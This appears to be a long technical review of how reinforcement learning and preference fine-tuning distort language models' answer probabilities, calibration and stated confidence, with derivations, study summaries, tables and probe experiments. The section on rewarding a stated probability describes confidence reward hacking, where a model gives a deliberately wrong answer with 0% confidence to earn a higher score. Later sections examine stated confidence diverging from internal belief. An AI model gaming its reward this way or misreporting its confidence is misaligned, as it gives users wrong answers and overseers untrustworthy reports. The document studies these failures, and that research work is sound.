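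No temperature can undo the flattery bonus. Dividing log-odds of −0.15 by any positive number leaves B ahead, although the model believes A.

### When training reveals the right answer

The formula with *p* assumes that the model remains uncertain. If it trains on the same question many times and the checker always accepts A, the model can learn that A is right. Setting *p* = 1 then gives the familiar rise of 1/β in the log-odds of A.

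*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same rise for the total probability of correct responses. If the reference model is correct 70% of the time and β = 0.1, the soft optimum is correct 99.998% of the time.

On such a question, the change in log-odds does not depend on what the model believed before training. The subtraction gives a belief of 1 if the checker accepts A and 0 if it accepts B, so the researcher has only recovered the answer key. To find a belief that the model formed from its own information, the researcher needs questions that were not in the training data.

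The shift of 1/β is the same for every question that training fully reveals, but the resulting accuracy depends on how often the reference model was already right. Dymetman calculates that for a model to be right 90% of the time, β must be 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. If the reference model is already right 90% of the time, β must be infinite.

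A similar problem arises within a single response when the model reasons before it answers. Damani and colleagues explain that a model typically commits to an answer during its reasoning, which inflates the probability of the answer tokens. After the words "so the answer must be A", both the tuned model and the reference model will almost certainly write A, so we can learn little about the original question from the difference between their logits at that token. The formula should use P(A) given the question alone, which means averaging over many samples of reasoning from each model.

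### Rewarding a stated probability

So far the reward has depended only on the answer. Developers can also have the model write down a confidence *c*, the probability that its answer is right, and reward the number. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, write the reward as *f*(*c*) for a right answer and *g*(*c*) for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

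$$p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c)$$

The reward is a proper scoring rule if this is highest at *c* = *p*. The Brier score, which penalises the squared error, has *f*(*c*) = −(1 − *c*)² and *g*(*c*) = −*c*². Its expected value simplifies to

$$-(c-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the best report is *p*. The log score, log *c* for a right answer and log(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, also makes *p* the best report, and it extends to more than two options. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses a log score for an agent's written line of beliefs and gives −200 to a line that a program can't parse. A reward for correctness alone has *f* = 1 and *g* = 0, so every report gets the same reward. Tan and colleagues call it only weakly proper. It gives the model no incentive to misreport its confidence, but it doesn't train the model to report its confidence accurately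 either.

A proper scoring rule can be understood as a collection of bets, one for every *t* between 0 and 1. Each bet pays 1 if the answer is right and loses *t*/(1 − *t*) if it is wrong, so it is worth taking when *p* is above *t*. A model that reports *c* takes all the bets with *t* below *c*. Reporting *p* is best on average, because a lower report passes up good bets and a higher one takes on bad ones. Tan and colleagues show how to turn any weighting of these bets into a reward. If the bet at *t* has the weight 2(1 − *t*), the total is the Brier score plus 1 for a right answer.

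With the KL penalty, the probability of each report at the soft optimum is

$$\pi(c) \propto \pi_{ref}(c)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(c-p)^2}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose that *p* is 0.7, the model can report only multiples of 10% from 0% to 100%, and the reference model assigns equal probability to all eleven reports. The tuned model then writes "70%" with probability 0.19 at β = 0.1, 0.56 at β = 0.01 and 0.9999 at β = 0.001. In each case, the belief is the 70% stated in the most likely report, not the probability of writing that report.

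*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for a training loss without a KL penalty. The loss sums the squared error of each possible report, weighted by the probability the model gives that report. The best policy puts all its probability on the permitted number closest to the chance of being right, so a model with a 0.667 chance of being right should always write "67%".

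At larger β, the best report and the average report can differ. With the Brier score and β = 0.1, the average in the example is 67%, because there are more permitted numbers below 70% than above it. Some proper rules also penalize errors of the same size differently depending on their direction. Under one that Tan and colleagues test, a report of 90% loses 0.13 points and a report of 50% loses 0.05, so a soft-optimal model would spread its reports mostly below 70%.

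A scoring rule can make the answer token's probability equal the belief if it scores that probability instead of a number the model writes. Cross-entropy does this for text during pretraining. The method of Sinha and colleagues does it for correctness by making probabilities proportional to rewards when there is no KL penalty. For example, if the expected rewards are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, the model says A with probability 0.7. Adding a KL penalty moves the policy part of the way towards the reference model.

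Rewarding only the report creates a different problem, which Tan and colleagues call confidence reward hacking. An honest report of 70% has an expected Brier score of −0.21, but a deliberately wrong answer with a report of 0% scores 0. Damani and colleagues prevent this by adding 1 point for a right answer. An honest report of *p* then has an expected reward of *p*², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right. The same fix fails for the log score because its penalties have no limit. If the best answer has a 20% chance of being right, giving it with an honest report earns −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a report of 0% still earns 0.

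Damani and colleagues' combined reward doesn't improve the answer token's calibration. If the model reports its confidence honestly, A is worth *p*² and B is worth (1 − *p*)², so the difference is again 2*p* − 1. In the original example at β = 0.1, a soft-optimal model would still choose A 99.2% of the time, and would most often write a confidence of 70% next to it.

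## What calibration tests on base and fine-tuned models show

If fine-tuning rewards correct answers, the theory predicts that a model's probability for its favored answer will rise above that answer's chance of being right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) made an early relevant comparison in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. They showed each model a question with lettered options and read off the probabilities of the letters. They measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), sorting the models' top answers into ten equal-sized groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. The largest base models were well calibrated on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, and even on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

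Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It became much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

In a quick side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested models trained with RLHF. The models looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. The researchers warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

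Soft action values could produce this result. For two answers and a calibrated reference model, the approximation in the previous section gives a corrective temperature of 1 + 1/(2β), so a temperature of 2.5 corresponds to β = 1/3 if a right answer is worth one point. The correction should then be slightly too strong for confident beliefs, turning 90% into 86% and 99% into 95%, but errors of that size are easy to miss in a plot with ten points. RLHF might instead have raised every probability to the power of 2.5 and rescaled, as a lower sampling temperature would. The correction would then be exact. Calibration that is "largely fixed" is compatible with both explanations.

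OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the same kind of comparison on part of MMLU, and its plots started the online argument over calibration. It also found that the base and tuned models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so post-training changed the model's apparent confidence but not its average accuracy. TruthfulQA was an exception, with large improvements after RLHF. That fits the earlier example of a popular misconception, where the reward overrides an answer that the model predicts people will write but doesn't believe. The improvements could also come from training data that taught the right answers, since OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.

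One reader in that argument had noticed that calibration errors were larger at high probabilities than at low ones. Much of this difference is arithmetic. With four options, any extra probability on the favored answer has to come from the other three, so each of their errors is smaller. If the beliefs are 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, and the reference model matches them, the soft optimum at β = 1/3 is 69%, 23%, 4% and 4%. The first option is 19 points too high and the others are 6 or 7 points too low. Raising the beliefs to the power of 2.5 produces the same pattern, with 76%, 21%, 1% and 1%.

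Few developers have published such plots since. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed nine technical reports and model cards for later models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration results in none. Most of the later evidence comes from outside researchers working with open models.

### Four explanations of the overconfidence

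| Explanation | What fine-tuning did | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Soft action values | Added a difference in value, divided by β, to the reference log-odds | Stretched probabilities that still rank questions by how sure the model is |
| Sharpening from a vanishing β | Moved nearly all probability to the favored answer | Confidence near 100% whether the answer is right or wrong |
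| Changed beliefs | Altered what the model takes to be true | Different favored answers, and the same change under other measures of belief |
| Changed format | Made the model respond to chat markers or a style of answering | Better calibration once the format is removed |

Soft action values turn into sharpening as β shrinks, so the two differ in degree. The practical question is whether enough information remains to recover the belief.

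ECE alone can't settle that. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model can get an ECE near zero by giving its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. Many researchers also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so stretching them without changing their order leaves it unchanged, while a loss of information lowers it.

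### Why base models are calibrated about meanings

The same answer to an open-ended question can be worded in many ways, a problem that multiple-choice questions avoid. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each open-ended question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" counted as one answer. For short or step-by-step math answers, a program extracted and compared the results. For trivia, another language model reduced each response to a short answer and judged which ones matched.

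The model's *semantic confidence* is the share of responses in the largest group, and the model is right if that group matches the correct answer. A semantically calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where it has 70% confidence.

They ran more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets, GSM8K and the mostly competition-level OpenMathInstruct-2, contain math problems. The other two, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, contain factual questions, and SimpleQA's were selected to be hard for GPT models. Each prompt contained five examples and asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for math problems, step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought).

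Pretraining never refers to groups of answers with the same meaning, so it is not obvious why a base model should be calibrated about them. The explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues offer starts from the loss. Take a set of questions on which a model has confidence *c* in its top answer and is right a fraction *a* of the time. Multiply the probability of every response that expresses the top answer by exp(τ), then rescale. The average cross-entropy loss on the correct answers changes by

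$$\log\big(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\big) - a\,\tau$$

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is *c* − *a*, so if *c* and *a* differ, a small change in τ lowers the loss. With *c* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.6, the best τ lowers the confidence to 0.6 and reduces the loss by 0.023 per question. A calibrated model can't be improved this way, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove the converse, that any model that can't be improved this way is calibrated.

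The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. It assumes that pretraining leaves no easy improvement unused, and that this improvement is easy for a model that writes one token at a time. The rescaled distribution is a soft optimum at β = 1, with the original model as the reference and a reward of τ for the top answer. To produce it token by token, the network must estimate at each step the probability that it will end up giving that answer, since this probability determines the soft value *V*. So a base model should be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't predict which answer is correct.

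Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in single words or full sentences. This held for models below one billion parameters as well as the largest. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with model size, but semantic calibration showed no such trend.

To test the mechanism, the researchers also trained small add-ons for five sizes of Qwen2.5 to predict the distribution of the model's final answers directly from a GSM8K question. The models tended to be calibrated where the add-ons predicted well. The add-ons did badly on chain-of-thought answers, where the models were also miscalibrated. The test doesn't need an answer key, so researchers could use it to identify likely miscalibration on questions without labelled answers.

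### Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning compared

The argument also applies to supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the cross-entropy loss, but it gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO or reinforcement learning. Many of the instruct models were indeed miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

The most informative comparison uses one family of models built on Mistral-7B. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated. Reinforcement learning has no matching comparison. Models trained with it appear only in the pooled instruct group, alongside models trained with other methods, so the group results can't isolate its effect on calibration.

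In the Mistral comparison, the change of training objective seems to best explain why the DPO model was less well calibrated than the supervised model. The supervised model had already learned to follow instructions, which is evidence against format as the main cause. Changed beliefs are not a natural explanation either, because demonstrations can teach a model new claims at least as directly as preference pairs can. However, this is one family of models, and DPO could produce either soft action values or near-total sharpening, depending on β and how far the margins grew before training stopped.

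### Chain of thought and the overconfident "base" models

Base models went from calibrated to underconfident when they reasoned step by step about math. On GSM8K, the most common final answer among the 50 responses was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of them. Instruct models were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of RLVR, seems to contradict this. It reports that several models, which it calls base models, all had ECEs above 30% on problems from the AMC, a high-school math competition, mostly because they were overconfident.

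The disagreement is partly about the word "base", which Ma and colleagues use for a model before RLVR. Their starting model, Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode, had already been post-trained, so its overconfidence is weak evidence about models with pretraining only. Their task also required reasoning and was harder than most of the tasks on which base models had proved calibrated.

The same model can appear underconfident or overconfident depending on how confidence is measured. Suppose that on each question in a set, a model reasons its way to the right answer in 60% of attempts and to various wrong answers in the rest. By the end of each attempt, it assigns 99% probability to the answer it is about to write. If confidence is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, it is 60%, and that answer is always right, so the model is underconfident by 40 points. If confidence is the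 probability of the answer tokens, it is 99%, but only 60% of the answers are right, so the model is overconfident by 39 points.

Ma and colleagues define token-based confidence as the probability of the whole sequence. They report an average confidence of about 88% for Qwen3-8B. This can't be the sequence probability if the sequence includes the reasoning, because a 500-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 99% has a total probability of 0.7%. The figure is more likely the probability of the final answer alone or a percentage that the model states.

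Their comparison before and after GRPO is more useful, because it follows one model through training. On the 2024 AIME, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A version of ECE that counts only overconfident groups rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Sharpening predicts these changes, and so do soft action values with a small β, although a fully converged model would have become even more confident on questions like those it trained on. Confidence measured at the end would also rise if the model's reasoning led to firmer conclusions.

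Ma and colleagues explain the rise with a proof that, without an entropy term, the optimal policy puts all its probability on one correct response. But that is only one of many optimal policies, as the earlier example with two right answers showed, so the reward alone doesn't force a model to settle on one response.

### Overconfidence caused by the algorithm

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that even a reward designed for calibration can produce overconfidence. They trained reasoning models to predict the probability of partly random yes/no events and rewarded the predictions with the log score. PPO produced well-calibrated models, as did RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. GRPO produced highly overconfident models with the same reward. Bereket and Leskovec trace the difference to GRPO's division of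 each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

To see roughly why this happens, suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's predictions cluster around 70%. A slightly higher prediction gains a little reward if the event occurs and loses 7/3 times as much if it doesn't. Because the event occurs 70% of the time, the gains and losses cancel on average. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group of rewards the same spread, which makes the gain and the loss equal in size. The higher prediction then gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 units on average, so training pushes the predictions towards 100%. The 0.4 is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the event's probability, and the same quantity drives a model rewarded for correctness to give the more likely answer every time.

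All three algorithms had the same event probabilities and reward, so none of the four explanations accounts for this result. The result also shows that reinforcement learning does not always destroy calibration.

### The chat template and the model's own answers

Chatbots receive their prompts in a template that marks which messages are the user's and which are the model's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured how much of the overconfidence comes from this template. The study tested six base models on MMLU, along with their tuned versions with and without the template. The last column below is the share of questions the tuned model got wrong with the template, which would be its ECE if it always put 100% on its choice.

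| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no template | ECE, tuned, with template | ECE if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% | 41.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% | 25.5% |

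(The last column assumes that the ECE covers only the chosen option. The paper describes it as covering all four, but an error as large as Gemma 3 4B's would hardly be possible then.)

Fine-tuning raised the ECE by 13.1 points on average and the template added another 2.7, about a sixth of the total increase. The split varied by model family, and for the two Llama models the template raised the ECE about as much as fine-tuning did.

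The families also differ in how overconfident they are. The Gemma models are close to the limit in the last column, which means they put nearly all their probability on their choice whether or not it is right. This is sharpening, and probabilities so close to 100% can retain little of the original belief. The Llama models are only a little more than halfway to the limit, which is consistent with soft action values with a moderate β.

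Fine-tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, so some favored answers changed. But the gain in accuracy alone would have reduced the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models whether each option was true and used the probability of the word "true" as the confidence. The average ECE was 9.6% for the base models and 28.8% for the tuned models with the template. Changed beliefs could explain this difference, but "true" is also a response, and fine-tuning can change how valuable it is.

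The researchers then showed tuned models the same answer twice, once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message. Confidence was higher for the model's own reply, by an average of 16 points when they measured the probability of "true", 18 points when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points when it chose from a scale between "very low" and "very high". The ECE was also higher for the model's own reply.

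The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, including ones it would not have chosen, so the model can't have given these answers extra credit just because it had reasons for choosing them. The weights, the question and the claim were identical in the two conditions, so a single belief can't explain both numbers. Both readings of the logits can explain them, since raters may prefer an assistant that stands by what it said, and a model that predicts transcripts would expect speakers to defend their own answers. Running the same test on a model with only supervised fine-tuning would help distinguish the two readings.

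### Stretched confidence or lost information

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a different measure, AUROC, to compare the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with the chat version, which had gone through RLHF. They drew 12 responses to each question and used the variation among them to predict whether the answer was right. The 12 responses came from a single wording of the question in one condition and from six paraphrases in another.

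| AUROC | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, 12 responses | 87.5% | 79.2% | 77.8% | 68.1% |
| Six wordings, 2 responses each | 88.1% | 83.6% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

With a single wording, the chat model was 8 to 10 points worse than the base model at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Paraphrasing closed about half of that gap for the chat model but barely helped the base model.

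The lower AUROC could come from lost information or from a stretched scale, which has the same effect with so few responses. If the chat model gives its most likely answer 99% of the time on one question and 99.9% on another, all 12 responses will agree 89% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. So the responses usually can't show on which question the model is more confident, even though its logits can. Cox and colleagues also sampled from the Llama models at a temperature of 0.6, which makes unlikely answers even rarer.

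The gain from paraphrasing shows that the chat model's answers depended more on wording. A small β can cause this by magnifying existing differences. Suppose a new wording raises the belief in answer A from 49% to 51%, and the reference model's probability moves with it. At β = 0.01, the tuned model's probability of answering A rises from 12% to 88%. Averaging over wordings would smooth out such jumps. But fine-tuning might also have taught the chat model responses tied to particular phrases, as happened with the implicit rewards that failed on paraphrases. The AUROC figures fit both explanations equally well.

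Logits are a better test of lost information than samples, and for some commercial models they suggest that some has been lost. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, a 2025 paper on passing hard questions from cheap models to expensive ones, reports that GPT-4o mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions and GPT-4o on 22.7%. No temperature can separate questions that have the same score. After recalibration, GPT-4o's ECE was at most 4.8% on every benchmark tested, but a fitted scale can achieve this without separating those questions, by assigning them all their average accuracy.

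Later work shows that a single temperature is often too crude. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predict a separate temperature for each token, because the distortion after RLHF varies. They report that this improves calibration by 10–50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. The right temperature would vary if the logits were soft action values, since confident beliefs need a lower one. It would also vary if training had changed the model's answers to some kinds of questions more than others.

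The shape of the distortion would be a sharper test. For two answers and a calibrated reference model, the shift in log-odds from soft action values levels off for confident beliefs. Raising all probabilities to a fixed power multiplies the log-odds instead, so the shift keeps growing:

| Belief | Shift in log-odds, soft action values at β = 1/3 | Shift in log-odds, power of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
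| 90% | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 6.9 |

The two accounts agree for uncertain questions and differ by a factor of more than two for confident ones. None of these comparisons includes a plot of the shift against the untuned model's probability, although anyone with an open model's logits from before and after fine-tuning could make one.

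## Other ways to measure what a fine-tuned model believes

If fine-tuning has distorted the probabilities a model gives its answers, a researcher can measure its beliefs in other ways. The base model's probabilities may still be accurate, the tuned model may be able to state its confidence in words, and its internal activations may contain information that its answers don't show. Developers can also train the model to report its confidence accurately. Each of these methods depends on an assumption about what fine-tuning changed.

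### Asking the base model

The simplest method is to ask the base model the question and read its probabilities. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use those probabilities to correct the tuned model's. Their method, DACA, uses multiple-choice questions without an answer key to find the single temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's. They assume that the base model is calibrated.

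The procedure works poorly when the two models favor different answers, because the base model's confidence is then in an answer the tuned model didn't choose. For example, the models might disagree on 30% of questions, with the tuned model right on half of those and the base model right on a quarter. Copying the base model's confidence would then make the tuned model underconfident by 25 percentage points on those questions, or 7.5 points overall. Disagreements also distort the fitted temperature. If the tuned model prefers A on a two-option question and the base model gives A only 40%, no temperature can bring A below 50%, so the best fit is an infinite temperature. DACA therefore ignores every question on which the models disagree.

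On MMLU, this correction reduced the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6%. Fitting the temperature to a small set of questions with known answers reduced it to 9.7%. Luo and colleagues also tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B from successive stages of training on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions:

| Training so far | ECE before correction | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.9% | 4.6% |
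| SFT and DPO | 25.1% | 5.4% |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 25.2% | 6.0% |

As in the Mistral comparison, DPO made calibration much worse than supervised fine-tuning alone. Adding RLVR afterwards made almost no difference.

A low ECE after correction is weak evidence that the base model shares the tuned model's beliefs. DACA reduced GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 21.2% to 7.0% using the base version of Gemma-3-12B, a much smaller model from another company. The method uses the base model only to set a single temperature, which may require only a rough idea of how hard the questions are.

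Leaving out disagreements also discards a lot of data. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found median disagreement rates of 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of math word problems. Their method keeps these questions but gives most weight to near-ties. To set the weight, it divides the probability the base model gives the tuned model's choice by the probability it gives its own. If these are 30% and 40%, the ratio is 0.75. The method then multiplies this by the average of the same ratio in several other base models. Average ECE fell from 6.7% with DACA to 5.1% on MedMCQA, and from 7.8% to 5.7% on MathQA.

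No weighting can recover knowledge that is missing from the base model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found signs that fine-tuning adds such knowledge. They copied activations (the numbers a network computes between its input and its logits) from a true statement into a model that was processing a similar false one, to see whether its answer changed to "TRUE". Copying from the base model to the tuned model almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. They conclude that the tuned model keeps the base model's representations of facts and develops new ones. On questions where the new representations matter, the base model gives a belief that the tuned model no longer holds.

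The base model's answer is also still a prediction of text, so it can repeat a popular misconception that its own information contradicts.

### Asking the tuned model in words

A fine-tuned model can state its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* shows a model the question, the options and its earlier answer, and asks it to choose, without reasoning, one of ten phrases ranging from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). This method works even when the developer hides the logits. But fine-tuning can change which phrase the model chooses, just as it can change any other response.

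Most released models state high confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave three models a large set of math questions and sampled ten responses to each question. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%.

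These reports can differ from the confidence implied by the logits. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared average stated confidence with average answer probability across tasks, models and prompts. The two had a weak positive association in base models and a correlation of −0.005 in instruction-tuned ones. However, both measures were often close to their maximum in the tuned models, which left little variation to correlate. Averages also can't show whether the measures agree on individual questions.

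*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers an explanation for the difference. The activations at the last token of the prompt produce the logits for the first token of the answer. Altering them did not affect the confidence the model later stated, but altering the activations just after the answer did. The model seems to evaluate the finished answer separately, so its stated confidence could be accurate even when the answer's logits are not. That confidence could also reflect things unrelated to truth, such as whether the model wrote the answer itself.

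*Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, reported their confidence, and later chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while calibrated token log-probabilities tracked correctness. Stated confidence may partly measure how willing the model is to commit to an answer.

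Other comparisons between stated confidence and logits have had mixed results. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which stated confidence was better calibrated and another in which token probabilities did better on less common questions. It shows that which measure does better can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are the same.

### Reading the activations

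A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. Du and colleagues built one by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true statements. The difference is a direction in activation space, and the probe classifies a new statement as true if its activations lie far enough along that direction.

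To test whether the direction survives fine-tuning, they built probes on five of six datasets of simple facts and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. Probes built on the base model were 81% to 99% accurate on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, always within four percentage points of probes built on the Instruct model itself. Adding the base model's direction to the Instruct model's activations, or subtracting it, also switched answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as the Instruct model's own direction did.

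The results were different for the direction associated with refusing requests. When the researchers added the Instruct model's own refusal direction while it read harmless requests, it refused all of them, but it refused 8% when they added the base model's refusal direction. We would expect this contrast if fine-tuning mainly changes which responses are valuable and leaves the representation of truth unchanged.

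The truth experiments used easy statements, such as which country a city is in, and the two models probably agreed on these anyway. The experiments also used activations from the last token of the prompt, when the model was about to write "TRUE" or "FALSE". The direction may therefore partly represent the next word, which would also explain why it controls the answer.

Du and colleagues also looked for the source of overconfidence. They examined entropy neurons, which scale all the logits up or down much as a temperature does. These neurons were largely the same in the base and tuned models, so they can't explain the change in confidence.

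Probes often predict a model's errors better than its stated confidence does. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes outperformed stated confidence in all three domains tested. On factual recall and logical reasoning, they nearly halved the calibration error and raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15. Probes were better calibrated when they used activations from after the model had written its solution rather than before. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 for probes on questions where stated confidence was close to chance.

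Part of this advantage comes from the labels. A probe trained on right and wrong answers learns how activations relate to correctness, whereas the model has to state its confidence without being corrected by those labels. A probe may also learn to recognize hard questions itself, and its output would then forecast accuracy well without reflecting a belief the model had.

Different signals inside one model can be unrelated. *Not One Belief* cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the direction that predicts accuracy is almost at right angles to the direction behind stated confidence. In the paper's own experiments, a probe was trained on a model's first answer, frozen, and applied again after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output moved with the answer the model kept. A measure that follows the answer in this way is of limited use for checking whether the answer matches the belief.

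### When decoded beliefs and actions diverge

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simple game with a known true state and known best moves. The player, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. At every step it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, wrote out its reasoning, and moved left, right, up or down. The data cover 200 runs and 3,194 decisions. For comparison, the researchers also made the model choose each move directly from the prompt, before any reasoning.

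To estimate beliefs, they trained probes to predict the player's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They used activations from the last three tokens of the prompt for the "before" measurement and the last three tokens of the reasoning for the "after" measurement. They then combined the three predictions into a probability for each of the 142 possible states.

To estimate values, they applied inverse reinforcement learning to the player's moves. Each state has a value *g*, computed as a weighted sum of its average activations. A move leads to a known next state, and the model of the player assumes that

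$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(g(\text{state reached by } a \text{ from } s)\big)$$

The researchers adjusted the weights to make the player's actual moves as probable as possible. The move probabilities come from the soft-optimal formula for a single step, with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives all four moves equal probability.

They then measured regret, the value lost by not choosing the best move, and split it into two parts. Write *u*(*s*,*a*) for the value of the state that move *a* leads to, and average over the decoded belief about *s*:

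$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_b u(s,b)\big] - \mathbb{E}[u(s,a)]}_{\text{expected regret}} = \underbrace{\max_b \mathbb{E}[u(s,b)] - \mathbb{E}[u(s,a)]}_{\text{belief–action gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_b u(s,b)\big] - \max_b \mathbb{E}[u(s,b)]}_{\text{value of knowing the state}}$$

Suppose the decoded belief gives 60% to a state where moving up is worth 1 and moving left is worth 0, and 40% to a state where these values are reversed. Moving right is worth 0.2 in both. A player that knew the state would always get 1, so the expected regret of moving right is 0.8. A player that doesn't know the state does best by moving up, which is worth 0.6 on average. A player that moves right therefore loses 0.4 by ignoring its belief and another 0.4 because its belief is uncertain.

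The measured averages were as follows. The last two columns cover only states that the probes had not seen in training:

| Quantity | All, before reasoning | All, after | Unseen states, before | Unseen states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
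| Entropy of decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

After reasoning, the moves fit the decoded beliefs better, although those beliefs had become less certain. On unseen states, the probes identified the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, so the better moves did not come from more precise decoded beliefs about the grid. Just before the model writes a move, its activations may contain less about where it is and more about where it is going, so the drop in probe accuracy may not mean that the model became less sure of its position.

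The value estimates are the weakest part of the study. On unseen states, they predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Since the researchers fitted the values to the player's own moves, perfect predictions would have left almost no gap. So some of the measured gap must be error in the value estimates, and some of its fall after reasoning may just reflect their better fit. The equal-probability reference is also a problem, because under it a habit of moving right would count as a preference about states or as an error. Before any reasoning, the model gave "right" an average probability of 66% when it eventually moved right, but gave "up" and "down" only 14% when it eventually chose them.

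Okcu and colleagues found more direct evidence by asking the model about the grid in words. In three cases where the model had chosen to move into a wall, it correctly reported that the direction was blocked. These cases are only illustrative, and each report came from a separate run, in which the model may have computed something it did not use in the original decision.

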